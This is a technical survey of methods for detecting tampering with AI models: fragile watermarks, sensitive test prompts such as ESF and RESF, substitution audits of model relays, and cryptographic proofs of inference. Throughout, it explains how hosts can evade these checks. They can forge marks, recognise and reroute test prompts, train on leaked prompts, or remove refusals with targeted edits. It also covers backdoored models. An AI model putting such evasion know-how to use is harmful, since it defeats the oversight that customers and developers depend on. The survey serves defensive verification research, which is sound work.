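An intact fragile watermark doesn't show that a model is unchanged if an attacker can alter the model and then restore a valid mark. *Digital Watermarking of video streams* (2019), a review of marks for images and video, calls this a rewatermarking attack. It has succeeded against published image watermarks. *On the Security of a Revised Fragile Watermarking Scheme* (2015) describes how an attacker could defeat an already revised scheme by applying a valid mark to tampered images with very little computation.

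Forging an ownership mark means adding a second mark to claim someone else's model. *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (2021) argues that adding a counterfeit requires retraining, which leaves the forger with a worse model than the stolen one. Developers of fragile marks cannot rely on this defense, because they have worked to embed marks with almost no loss in accuracy.

Gao and colleagues recommend three precautions in their self-embedding paper. The mark should depend on the contents of the weights, because an attacker could restore a fixed pattern. The weights should also depend on one another, so that a forger has to make all of them consistent again. Reading the mark should require a secret key.

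Without a secret key, a forger who knows the reversible scheme could alter the model and embed a fresh hash of it. Guan and colleagues argue that their method is secure because nobody can find two models with the same hash, but this forgery does not require a matching hash. They mention encrypting the hidden data, but do not explain in their protocol how anyone who downloads the model could check it without also getting the means to forge it.

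DeepiSign-G uses the same secret key to write and read the mark. The check runs on the customer's system, and the threat model includes attackers who have broken into that system. Abuadbba and colleagues rely on the key staying secret and did not test an attacker who has it. Their prototype chose where to hide the mark using a simple random-number generator, which they say a more sophisticated one could replace. A digital signature avoids the weakness of a shared key because checking it takes only the public key.

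### Little evidence from language models

In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that research on fragile watermarks had dealt mainly with image classifiers, and they called for tests on text, audio and video. *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (2024) extended fragile watermarks to networks that produce images. The text classifier in DeepiSign-G only sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and it was an older type of network than today's language models.

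For language models, the high detection rates are therefore a better guide to some methods than to others. A mark like DeepiSign-G's depends on arithmetic with the weights that is not specific to images, although lower-precision weights would leave less room for hidden bits. Keyed triggers depend on a classifier choosing one label from a short list. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, often with some randomness, so the results for ResNet do not show how often an unchanged language model would fail the test.

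Work on language models in 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on ownership fingerprints, which have to survive changes. One project also aims to detect tampering. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a robust signal and a fragile one into every token a model generates. Intact text carries both signals, and only the robust one remains after someone edits it. In tests with two language models, this method detected more tampering than the other methods compared. However, the signals are in the text, so they reveal edits to the model's output, not changes to its weights.

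## ESF: test prompts for language models run by someone else

A customer who rents access to a language model sees only its answers, and a dishonest host can misreport a hash of the weights. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, point out that the host could return the original file while serving a different one. Su and colleagues found that ordinary questions also make poor tests. A *sensitive fingerprint* is an input chosen because even a small change to the weights changes the model's answer to it.

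Efficient Sensitive Fingerprinting, or ESF, finds such inputs for language models. It adapts an older idea from image classifiers.

### Images that react to small changes in the weights

He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), looked for the input whose output would move most if somebody changed the weights. The owner doesn't know in advance what the change will be, so they used the gradient. If f(W, x) is the output for weights W and input x, they define the sensitivity of x as

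S(x) = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

S is the sum of the squared derivatives of every output with respect to every weight. The owner starts from a natural image and adjusts its pixels to raise S, stopping before the image looks odd. He et al. computed S only for the last layer's weights, arguing that every existing attack had to modify that layer.

A single image can miss a change to the weights. If a neuron outputs zero for that image, altering its outgoing weights doesn't affect the answer, because the model multiplies them by zero. The researchers therefore generated 500 candidate images and picked a few that together activated as many neurons as possible.

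The table shows the percentage of altered models that went undetected when the host returned only its top label.

| Alteration | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 5.93 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stop signs misread as speed limits | 2.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Compressed weights | 48.93 | 15.56 | 4.72 | 0.04 |

To get the miss rate for the altered stop signs down to one in 100 million, a customer would need 309 ordinary images but only 3 sensitive ones. There were no false alarms, because an unaltered classifier gives the same image the same label every time.

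### Images on the border between labels

Another approach is to look for inputs close to a classifier's decision boundaries, as Yin and colleagues also did for their trigger images. In *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, Bai, He and colleagues (2024) adjust an image until K labels are about equally likely. They do this by maximising the entropy of the K probabilities, −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ, which reaches log K when the labels tie.

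Detection improved with more labels. On a ten-class image classifier altered by a targeted attack, checking one image detected the change 35.7% of the time with K = 2 labels and 65.2% with K = 10. With five images and a large enough K, the method detected every alteration tested.

The paper's mathematical argument is weaker than these results. It measures sensitivity by the cross-entropy between the old and new predictions, and assumes that tampering changes each probability by zero on average. The expected sensitivity then equals the entropy of the original prediction. But the formula gives the same value for an untouched model, so it measures how uncertain the original prediction was and gives little information about how far tampering moves it.

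*Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (2024) uses pairs of images on opposite sides of the border, so a label is likely to flip whichever way the border moves. *SDBF*, a 2025 method for classifiers, reports that border methods clearly outperform gradient-based ones, but ESF still starts from the gradient.

### How ESF finds sensitive prompts

Unlike classifiers, language models have billions of weights and often give different answers to the same prompt. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) deals with both problems.

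They define sensitivity much as He and colleagues did, as the norm (overall size) of the gradient. Searching for prompts with a large gradient means taking derivatives of derivatives, which is slow on a large model. But a language model's last layer is a simple multiplication. If a stands for the activations that enter it, the layer computes a score for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W_L · a + b

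The derivative of a token's score with respect to one of its weights is just the activation that the weight multiplies. Adding up the squares over all d tokens and taking the square root gives

‖∂z/∂W_L‖ = √d · ‖a‖

Since d is fixed, making the last layer more sensitive is the same as making ‖a‖ larger, which requires only first derivatives. NeuroPots uses the same relationship to attract attackers.

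To extend this result from one layer to the rest of the model, Bai and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that the sensitivities of any two layers stay within constant factors of each other. They conclude that raising one layer's sensitivity always raises the others. This doesn't follow, because the ratio between two sensitivities can still vary within those limits, so one can rise while the other falls. In a test on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, though, the sensitivities of the last layer and the whole model did rise together.

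The shortcut makes detection somewhat less accurate. With one prompt, ESF detected a backdoor in the last three layers of Qwen-2.5-0.5B 47.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% for prompts made from the full gradient. With five prompts, the figures were 99.6% and 100%. But the shortcut also reduced the time needed to make a prompt by about 70%, from 17 minutes to 5 for Llama-3-8B.

### Checking answers that vary

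The complete procedure is as follows:

1. The model's owner generates 2,500 sensitive prompts and keeps the best 500.
2. For each prompt, the owner records the 50 tokens that the original model is most likely to produce first.
3. A trusted third party stores the prompts and the lists.
4. A customer who wants to run a test gets one prompt at random, plus others chosen to be far apart.
5. The customer sends the prompts to the host. If the first token of any answer is not on its list, the test reports tampering.

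Services commonly restrict a model to its 50 most likely tokens at each step. Under that setting, an unaltered model can only output tokens from that list, however random the sampling.

"Far apart" refers to the activations a that each prompt produces. The third party repeatedly adds the prompt that is farthest from its nearest already-chosen prompt. Prompts with similar activations tend to miss the same changes, so spreading them out serves the same purpose as covering many neurons did for images. In one test with two prompts, this selection method raised detection from 61.6% to 88.2%.

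### Detection on five language models

Bai and colleagues tested two Qwen models, two Llama models and Mistral-7B, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made ten altered copies for each kind of change. The fine-tuning used 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. For the backdoors, 10% of the examples contained a trigger. The table gives detection rates as percentages.

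| Change | One prompt, range across models | Five prompts, lowest model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 72.0–100 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 56.2–80.0 | 99.8 |
| Fine-tuning, last three layers | 45.6–95.2 | 100 |
| Backdoor, all weights | 76.4–100 | 100 |
| Backdoor, LoRA | 62.8–86.6 | 99.8 |
| Backdoor, last three layers | 47.6–95.8 | 99.6 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 55.6–81.2 | 99.6 |
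| 8-bit quantisation | 43.4–66.2 | 99.2 |

The lowest detection rate with one prompt, 43.4%, is for Qwen-2.5-7B after 8-bit quantisation. If five prompts each had an independent 43.4% chance of detecting the change, at least one would detect it about 94% of the time. The measured rate with five prompts was 99.4%, so spreading the prompts out probably helped here too.

The researchers also simulated a host that swaps in a different model. One prompt detected at least 99.8% of swaps between families, such as Llama for Qwen. Swaps within a family were harder to detect, and the lowest detection rate was 66.6% with one prompt and 99.8% with five.

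### RESF asks the same question many times

ESF judges each prompt by a single token. In Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, several of the same researchers describe a test that repeats each prompt up to 100 times and looks at the whole pattern of first tokens. It uses the entropy of the next-token distribution, H, which is low when the model is nearly certain what to write. The score for a prompt is

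J(x) = ‖∇H(x)‖ − λH(x)

The gradient term favours prompts for which the model's certainty changes quickly as the weights change. The entropy term, weighted by λ, favours prompts to which the original model gives nearly the same answer every time, so that chance variation is small. On a fully fine-tuned backdoored Qwen2.5-0.5B, one prompt detected the change 64.3% of the time with the gradient term alone, 42.9% with the entropy term alone and 89.4% with both.

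The test raises an alarm in two situations. One is when a token outside the recorded list appears too early. For example, if such tokens have a total probability of 0.1% in the original model, an unchanged model should produce one within the first 11 queries only about 1% of the time.

The other is when the proportions look wrong. A host may legitimately change the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choices more or less random. Lowering it raises every probability to some power β and rescales them:

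qᵢ = pᵢ^β / Σⱼ pⱼ^β

Suppose the original model chooses among three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With β = 2 these become about 78%, 20% and 2%. The order stays the same, so no temperature could turn them into 30%, 60% and 10%. RESF finds the β that best fits the observed answers, then uses a standard chi-squared test, which measures the mismatch between observed and expected counts, to decide whether the remaining difference is too large to be due to chance.

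| | ESF | RESF |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per prompt | 1 | up to 100 |
| Detection with one prompt | 43.4–100% | 32.0–89.4% |
| Detection with five prompts | at least 99.2% | at least 96.4% |

These ranges cover fine-tuning, backdoors and quantisation, but not swapped models. The two papers used similar alterations but did not compare the methods directly. RESF was often weaker on LoRA fine-tuning and stronger on 8-bit quantisation. Its main advantage is the way it allows for temperature, but it is slow to set up because its score requires second derivatives. Making 100 prompts for a 7B model took about eight hours on two GPUs.

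Hu and colleagues also give an incorrect bound on false alarms. They state that the original model's chance of producing anything other than its most likely token is at most H/log|V|, where H is the entropy and |V| is the vocabulary size. A model split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, so with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens the bound would be about 6%, but the true chance is 50%. The two alarm rules don't depend on this bound, and low entropy still makes an answer more predictable, so the error affects the theory more than the method.

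### Random changes and targeted edits

Bai and colleagues link sensitivity to detection by assuming that tampering adds a random change, ΔW, with

E[ΔW] = 0 and E[ΔW ΔWᵀ] = (ρ²/n) · I

Here n is the number of weights, ρ sets the overall size of the change and I is the identity matrix. All weights are expected to move equally far, with no preferred direction and no correlation between them. On average, such a change shifts the model's most likely tokens by at least a constant times the prompt's sensitivity.

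Someone who wants to remove refusals makes a targeted change to the weights rather than a random one. Abliteration, for instance, suppresses one particular direction. A guarantee about the average random change doesn't cover a specific edit, which might barely affect the model's outputs on these prompts.

The experiments are more reassuring than the theory, because ESF detected fine-tuning and quantisation, which aren't random either. RESF also detected a small change, ten steps of backdoor training on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 98.8% of the time with five prompts but only 37.7% with one. Neither team tested abliteration, or an attack that flips a few bits in a language model. The tests that limited fine-tuning to particular layers changed only the last three, close to where ESF measures sensitivity. Qi and colleagues found many safety-critical weights in the middle layers of dense models. The effect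 of an edit there would still have to pass through the later layers to change an answer, so the prompts might well detect it, but nobody has published that test.

### An alarm means "changed"

ESF flags quantised models almost as reliably as backdoored ones. He and colleagues treat secret compression as a breach of contract, because the customer is paying for a larger model than the host is running. But for a customer who only wants to know whether the model still refuses harmful requests, these flags are mostly false alarms.

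The detection rate doesn't show what kind of change was made either. LoRA fine-tuning on harmless examples and LoRA fine-tuning with a backdoor produced overlapping ranges of detection rates in every comparison. He and colleagues listed this limitation in 2018, and noted that the owner has to make new test inputs after every authorised update. The owner of a hosted model that changes often would have to regenerate the prompts and their lists each time, then send them to everyone who runs the test.

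### False-alarm rates that don't add up

Bai and colleagues also tested hosts whose sampling settings differed from those used to make the lists. There were no false alarms when the host sampled from 50 tokens or fewer. When it sampled from the 100 most likely tokens, an unaltered model could produce a token outside the list. The reported false-alarm rate was 11.2% with one prompt and 2.8% with five.

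The false-alarm rate should have risen when ESF used five prompts instead of one. ESF reports tampering if any prompt gives an unexpected token, so each added prompt is another chance for a false alarm. If each of the five independently had an 11.2% chance of a false alarm, the combined rate would be about 45%. Even if the prompts always gave false alarms together, the rate would stay at 11.2%. Prompt selection doesn't explain the drop, because the researchers chose the first of the five at random, just as they chose the single prompt.

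The paper's appendix repeats the 2.8% figure for five prompts without explaining it. The 2.8% and 11.2% figures may be swapped, since a rate of 2.8% per prompt would give about 13% for five, which is close to 11.2%. That would be a worse result, because ESF needs five prompts for its high detection rates.

The detection rates in the same experiment are also puzzling. For a backdoor in the last three layers, one prompt detected 98.2% of cases when the host sampled from 10 tokens but only 47.8% when it sampled from 100, even though sampling from more tokens should make an unexpected one more likely. The pattern would make sense if the lists had been shortened to match the sampling, but the paper says they stayed at 50.

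RESF's false-alarm rates also fall with more prompts. They range from 0.24% to 1.52% with one prompt and from 0.01% to 0.54% with five. Hu and colleagues define their test for one prompt at a time, so they may have combined the five results by some other rule. Raising the temperature from the recorded 0.7 to 1.0 increased the rate to only 2.12%. On these figures, RESF handles a change in sampling better, but a customer using either method would want to measure false alarms on a trusted copy of the model first.

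### Change detection without the original weights

Making ESF or RESF prompts requires the original weights. Anyone with a trusted copy of an open-weight model, including its developer, can publish prompts for it, but customers of a closed model depend on its developer to provide them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this by using ordinary queries to find "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token, like images on the border between labels. The customer records how often each token appears, then repeats the queries later to check whether the frequencies have changed. The method matched the accuracy of approaches that use more of the model's output, at one-thirtieth of the cost of the next-best method that uses only tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) instead monitors the probabilities a model assigns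 to tokens. A one-token prompt is enough to detect small changes, but only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, returned these probabilities.

Both methods take their reference value from the host, so they can show that a model changed between March and April, but not that the March version was the one the developer released. In 2024, Bai, He and colleagues made the same objection to an earlier method, which built test images by querying a deployed classifier that might already have been altered.

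### Leaked prompts and strange prompts

A host that knows a test prompt can train an altered model to keep giving the expected answer. To measure the effect, Bai and colleagues gave half of ESF's prompts to a simulated attacker. As the attacker trained on them, detection with one leaked prompt fell to 0%, while detection with the other half declined only slightly.

Earlier tests on classifiers gave broadly similar results. In the border experiments, the leaked images became useless and the rest lost about ten percentage points. He et al. even found that training on some sensitive images made an attacker easier to catch with others. The miss rate for one image fell from 12.26% to 4.82%.

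So a leak does limited damage, but the host sees every prompt a customer sends, and any of them could leak this way. If customers never reuse a prompt, a pool of 500 is enough for 100 tests of five prompts each. The third party also has to be careful about who receives the prompts, since a dishonest host could pose as a customer.

Even without a leak, the host may recognize the test prompts if they look strange enough. ESF's raw prompts had an average perplexity of more than 5.5 million, compared with 20.29 for 20-token excerpts from Alpaca. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a host could easily pick them out and send them to an unaltered copy of the model. They then added a term that kept each prompt close in meaning to a natural sentence. This reduced perplexity to 65.79, but it also reduced the detection rate to 27.6% with one prompt and 93.4% with five.

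Hiding the prompt inside ordinary text looks more promising. When the researchers spread 20 optimised tokens through a 100-token passage, the average perplexity was 42.67. They describe detection as comparably high but give no figure. RESF's raw prompts had an average perplexity of 5,729, which a similar method reduced to 32.19, again without published detection rates.

Bai and colleagues argue that cloud services mostly filter for harmful content and don't check whether a prompt reads naturally. That is a fair point about honest hosts, but a dishonest host would have good reason to start checking. Wording the test prompts more naturally may not keep such a host from detecting them, because *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) proves that a test input's sensitivity can reveal that it is a test.

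## Providers that recognise the test queries

A host that recognises a customer's test prompts can answer them from an unaltered copy of the model and give everyone else the altered one. Keeping each prompt secret does not prevent this if all the prompts made by one method share a recognisable feature.

*The Fingerprinting Paradox*, by Hoque, Riya and two colleagues at the University of Tennessee (November 2026), gives a mathematical reason to expect that providers recognise the test queries: the sensitivity that makes an input a good test also sets it apart from ordinary inputs.

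### Excess sensitivity

Take an image classifier and a collection of altered versions of it. The sensitivity of an input, s(x), is the probability that a randomly chosen altered version gives it a different label from the original. The *excess sensitivity* of a test method is

Δ = (average s for test inputs) − (average s for ordinary inputs)

A method needs a positive Δ to be worth using, because otherwise the customer could just send ordinary images.

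The theorem concerns how well anyone could tell the two kinds of input apart. It uses *balanced accuracy*, the average of two shares: the tests correctly recognised as tests, and the ordinary inputs correctly recognised as ordinary. Guessing at random gives 50%. For the best possible recogniser,

balanced accuracy ≥ (1 + |Δ|)/2

The proof starts from the fact that test inputs and ordinary inputs would have the same average sensitivity if they came from the same distribution. Sensitivity runs from 0 to 1, so if the averages differ by Δ, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least Δ. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. By a standard result in statistics, the best recogniser's balanced accuracy is (1 + distance)/2.

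The border images of Bai, He and colleagues, for which many labels are almost equally likely, make a good worked example. Altered models changed the label of 45.8% of these images and 7.1% of ordinary ones, so Δ is 0.387. Suppose someone had only this clue and called an input a test whenever its label changed. They would be right about 45.8% of the tests and 92.9% of the ordinary images. The average is 69.3%, which is what the formula gives:

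(1 + 0.387)/2 ≈ 0.693

The theorem only sets a minimum, at which more than half of the tests would go unrecognised. The recognisers that Hoque and colleagues built did far better.

### What filtering costs the verifier

The researchers tested five methods on all nine combinations of three image architectures (ResNet-50, MobileNetV3 and ViT-B/16) and three sets of images. For each combination they made 30 modified models, 270 in all. The modifications were fine-tuning of the last layer, targeted attacks, backdoors, bit flips, quantisation and pruning.

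Three of the methods appeared earlier: the border images, SDBF and the sensitive images of He, Zhang and Lee. PublicCheck uses an image-generating model to find images just past the point where the label changes. MiSentry searches for images on which the original model disagrees with a set of modified models, and keeps the classifier's uncertainty about these images within a normal range.

When the host knew which method the verifier was using, it recognised 96.1% to 100% of the tests. The next table shows the results when the host answered those tests from the original model. The last column gives the number of inputs a verifier would have to send for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels.

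| Method | Δ | Tests recognised | Labels changed, no filtering | Labels changed, with filtering | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border images | 0.387 | 99.9% | 45.8% | 0.016% | 96,400 |
| SDBF | 0.423 | 100% | 49.4% | at most 0.002% | at least 708,000 |
| Sensitive images | 0.059 | 99.8% | 13.0% | 0.010% | 151,400 |
| PublicCheck | 0.223 | 98.1% | 29.4% | 0.38% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 0.137 | 96.1% | 20.8% | 0.61% | 2,589 |
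| Ordinary images | – | 1.2% (by mistake) | 7.1% | 7.0% | 221 |

A test helps the verifier only if it gets past the filter and its label changes. If d is the share of tests recognised and S is the share whose labels change, and the two are independent, the useful share is

(1 − d) · S

For MiSentry this comes to about 0.82%, but the measured figure was 0.61%. The filter tends to remove the most revealing images, so the remaining images reveal less than average.

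Requiring ten changed labels is stricter than a verifier of classifiers needs, since one change is normally enough. At the measured rates, finding one change would take about 42 ordinary images or 493 MiSentry images, so the comparison is much the same.

The host loses very little when it mistakes an ordinary image for a test, because the user simply gets an answer from the original model, which they were paying for anyway. The main expense is keeping the original model available, which would matter most to a host that swapped in a smaller model to save money.

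Ordinary images compare well here mainly because the filter ruined the alternatives. The figure of 221 averages six quite different modifications. Quantisation changed 21% of ordinary labels, but fine-tuning the last layer changed only 0.24%, and at that rate seeing ten changes would take roughly 6,500 images. A customer who stops using special inputs again faces the problem that Su and colleagues described, in which a careful edit leaves nearly all ordinary answers unchanged.

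### When the host does not know the method

Recognising the tests is harder for a host that doesn't know how the verifier makes them. Recognisers trained on all five methods together still caught at least 90.8% of the tests from each. When the researchers left one method out of the training, recognition of its tests stayed at 98% or above for the border images, SDBF and the sensitive images, but fell to 65.7% for MiSentry and 54.4% for PublicCheck.

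The worst pairing for the host was a recogniser trained only on MiSentry and used to filter PublicCheck images. It caught about a quarter of them, and the verifier needed only 66 queries for ten changes, about a third of the number for ordinary images. Hoque and colleagues say such cases were a small minority.

A verifier might gain some protection by keeping its method private, but secrecy is a weak basis for a standard that many customers are supposed to use. Published methods mostly assume that the attacker knows the algorithm.

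### MAZE and the limits of disguise

The obvious fix is to make tests look more ordinary. The researchers first tried this by tightening MiSentry's limits on uncertainty, using ResNet-50 and ImageNet. Recognition fell from 95.0% to 72.4%, but the share of labels that changed also fell, from 26.8% to 17.6%. By the formula above, the useful share rises from about 1.3% to 4.9%, which is still below the 7.0% average for ordinary images.

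They then designed MAZE, a method that also keeps each test close to ordinary images in the model's internal activations and rejects images whose label is too uncertain. Recognition fell to 60.5% on average, partly because MAZE failed to find an acceptable change for 26.2% of its images and sent them unmodified. Excluding those images, recognition was 76.4%.

The bigger problem was that MAZE's modified images were barely more sensitive to model changes than ordinary images. Altered models changed the labels of 7.19% of the modified images and 7.10% of the ordinary ones. Uncertain images are the most likely to change label, so discarding them makes the tests much less useful.

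*The Fingerprinting Paradox* reports that a verifier needs 216 MAZE images to get ten label changes, slightly fewer than the 221 needed with ordinary images. But only the figure for ordinary images accounts for the host's filter. If the host removed 76.4% of the MAZE images, and the removals were independent of the label changes, the verifier would need about 920, which would make MAZE clearly worse than ordinary images.

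The theorem explains only part of this. He, Zhang and Lee's sensitive images had the smallest excess sensitivity, 0.059, for which the theorem guarantees a balanced accuracy of only 52.9%, but the host recognised 99.8% of them. Hoque and colleagues conclude that much of the recognisability comes from traces left by the process that generates the inputs, not from sensitivity itself.

This makes the paradox less absolute than the title suggests. At MiSentry's Δ of 0.137, the theorem would allow tests that a host could recognise with only 56.9% balanced accuracy, but the actual figure was 95.6%. A better method could therefore make tests that are much harder to recognise. MAZE was one failed attempt at this, but other methods could still succeed.

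### How far the result reaches

All of these experiments used image classifiers, and the verifier saw only the top label. Hoque and colleagues mention ESF as related work but did not test it, so there is no measured recognition rate for its prompts. They limit their conclusions to the methods, models and kinds of tampering they tried. Their recognisers did not use query timing or the sending account's history, which a real host could also check.

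The proof works for any input, not just images, and for any yes-or-no sign of change, such as whether a language model's first token is on a list. Sampling makes such a sign noisier, and nobody has measured Δ for ESF. But the existing results fit the pattern, since making ESF's prompts read more naturally also made them less sensitive.

### Auditing with ordinary-looking questions

One way to address this is to use real questions instead of optimised inputs. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. A relay can save money by advertising an expensive model and sending requests to a cheap one. The auditor can't inspect the weights but can buy access to the official service and use it as the reference.

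KBF stands for "knowledge boundary as fingerprint", where the boundary lies between facts a model recalls reliably and facts it doesn't know. Nearly every model knows common facts, so questions about them do little to identify which model is answering. For very obscure facts, even the same model gives different answers each time. Some questions fall in between, and a model answers them consistently, sometimes with the same wrong answer, while other models answer differently. For example, when asked for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, an industrial chemical, GPT-5.4 gives 126 °C.

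Fang and colleagues measured this with four models:

| Type of question | Same model repeats its answer | Other models give that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near the boundary | 84–93% | 44–79% |
| Beyond the boundary | 39–45% | lower, but hard to separate from noise |

For common facts, other models matched the recorded answer 78–96% of the time.

The audit works as follows:

1. The auditor asks the official model to propose numerical facts in 15 fields, such as chemistry, astronomy and programming.
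2. The auditor asks each question several times under different settings and keeps those with stable answers. For most models, the auditor also drops questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way.
3. The auditor asks the official model once more and counts how often it disagrees with its own recorded answers. A statistical upper limit on that rate, p₀, allows for bad luck in the count.
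4. The auditor sends the questions to the relay and counts the mismatches. If a mismatch rate of p₀ would produce that many less than 5% of the time, the audit reports a different model.

GPT-5.4, for instance, gave inconsistent answers to 1.6% of its 317 questions. The upper limit is about 4%, so a relay would have to give about 20 mismatched answers before the audit raised an alarm.

In tests on 16 commercial models, KBF caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself, or in 28 more in September 2026. When system prompts and temperature were changed on five of the models, KBF still caught all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 checks. One audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model to check, cost about $0.67.

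A relay can also cheat on only some requests. In simulations with two rounds of questions, KBF reached 95% detection when the relay diverted between 15% and 34% of requests to a budget model. For substitutes in the same class as the original, the share had to be between 22% and 55%.

The researchers then audited real relays and flagged 7 of 28 services on six platforms. Six of the seven advertised Claude models, and two of the seven were close to the threshold. Fang and colleagues describe KBF as a way to decide what to investigate, and say a flag doesn't prove what the relay did or why.

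KBF is much less useful for detecting changes to a model's weights. It flagged none of nine services that ran quantised copies, which the researchers count as a strength. A more sensitive question-by-question comparison distinguished four of the nine from the reference. The researchers did not test copies with refusals removed. Removing refusals would probably leave most of the boiling points the model gives unchanged, so KBF might well still identify the copy as the original model.

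KBF doesn't escape the theorem entirely either. Its questions work because a substitute model is more likely to answer them differently, which is a form of excess sensitivity. It does avoid the strange text that optimisation produces. The original format is still fairly distinctive, with up to ten fill-in-the-blank questions in one request, so the researchers also tested naturally worded versions sent one at a time. These caught all ten substitutions they tried. The researchers report no recognition rates for any format and say KBF offers no cryptographic security against a relay that recognises its questions perfectly.

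### Proving the whole computation

Customers can also demand evidence of how the host produced an answer. If they can demand it for any answer, the host gains nothing by recognising test prompts. The evidence can come from hardware attestation or from mathematical methods.

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that running a committed set of weights on the customer's prompt produces the answer the host sent. The proof does not reveal the weights. In *NanoZK* (2026), the host proves each layer separately, so several computers can share the work, and hashes link each layer's output to the next layer's input. The verifier also checks that the commitment to the weights matches the model's announced identity. Without that step, the proof would show only that some model had produced the answer.

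These proofs cover every operation, which makes them slow. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) takes 388 seconds to prove an inference by Llama-2-7B and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. Proving has become faster since then. In *Sable* (2026), a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. A prompt of about 4,000 tokens with a 16-token answer took 1.86 seconds to run, so the proof would take about a minute and a half. That might be acceptable for an occasional audit, but hardly for every message in a conversation.

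Like a signature on a model file, even a perfect proof cannot show that the weights are safe.

### TOPLOC: a fingerprint of the last layer

An approach that takes less computation is to record some of the model's activations and let somebody else recompute them. An ordinary hash won't work, because different GPUs round numbers differently. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) found that rounding mostly affects small activations, while the largest stay nearly the same.

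The method records the 128 largest activations in the last layer once every 32 tokens and encodes their positions and values as a 258-byte polynomial. The verifier runs the trusted model on the prompt and the answer, then checks whether its largest activations match the recorded ones within set limits. This is faster than generating the answer because the GPU can process a finished text all at once.

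Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in their experiments, with no false alarms across different GPUs and software. But the verifier needs the weights and a GPU large enough to run them. TOPLOC can also miss a change that barely alters the largest values in the last layer.

### TensorCommitments: spot checks the host cannot prepare for

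Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) aim for something between the two in *TensorCommitments*. The host must commit to a record of the whole computation before it learns which parts the verifier will check.

1. A trusted party publishes a set of parameters once, and destroys the secret numbers used to make them.
2. The host runs the model and keeps the activations of every layer.
3. The host fits a polynomial, f, through those activations and sends the verifier a short commitment to it.
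4. The verifier chooses some layers, and some entries within them.
5. The host reveals those entries, with proofs that they match the commitment.
6. The verifier recomputes the chosen entries from their inputs and the trusted weights, and allows a small tolerance for rounding.

The commitment has the form

C = g^f(τ₁, …, τₘ)

Here the τs are the secret numbers, and g belongs to a mathematical group in which nobody knows a practical way to recover an exponent. The host can compute C from the published parameters without knowing the secrets. Once it has sent C, it cannot feasibly give two different values for the same entry. Anyone who kept the secrets could, so the setup has to be run honestly.

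The verifier detects tampering in the sixth step, by redoing part of the arithmetic with the correct weights. The commitment alone would not reveal it, because a host could run an altered model and commit truthfully to that model's activations.

A polynomial in several variables, arranged like the activations, takes less time to fit than a polynomial in one variable. In one test on 4,096 values, going from one variable to two cut the fitting time from 4.1 to 0.125 seconds. For longer conversations, a tree joins the commitments under a single root.

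### Cost and coverage compared

Baser and colleagues compared the three approaches on LLaMA2-13B, for which one inference took 10.2 seconds.

| | zkLLM | TOPLOC | TensorCommitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the computation checked | every operation | last layer | sampled entries in chosen layers |
| Extra time for the host | 803 s | 0.141 s | 0.099 s |
| Time for the verifier | 3.95 s | 0.081 s | 0.012 s |
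| GPU memory for the verifier | none | 71 GB | none |
| Attacks detected | 100% | 82.6% | 96.0% |

The zkLLM figures conflict with those in *TOPLOC*, which gives 986 seconds to make a proof for the same model and 803 seconds to check it. *TOPLOC* probably lists the proving time of 803 seconds as the checking time. A checking time of about four seconds also fits much better with the 2.4 seconds for the 7B model.

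The detection rates need cautious interpretation because the TensorCommitments team chose the attacks and designed some of them to leave the last layer nearly unchanged. TensorCommitments and TOPLOC did about equally well on the simpler attacks from Ong's team. The gap was wider for hosts that cut costs. TensorCommitments detected 4-bit weights 90% of the time, compared with 62% for TOPLOC, and detected weights replaced with a simpler approximation 92% of the time, compared with 73%. On three newer models from the Qwen and Gemma families, detection rates were between 94.9% and 96.3%, similar to those on LLaMA2.

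Missing one answer in ten would matter little if the misses were random, since a customer can check many answers. It matters more if the same small edit escapes every time. Baser and colleagues give a limit on the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong computation. Apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, it is

P(accept) ≤ 1 − p · [1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

Here p is the chance that the verifier picks an altered layer, ρ is the share of that layer's entries that are wrong by more than the tolerance, and k is the number of entries it samples. If p is 0.5, k is 20 and a tenth of the entries are wrong, the limit is about 56%, and a few repeated checks would almost certainly expose the host. If only one entry in a thousand is wrong, the limit is 99%. An edit confined to a few neurons could therefore go undetected for a long time, and one whose effects stay within the tolerance may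 never be detected.

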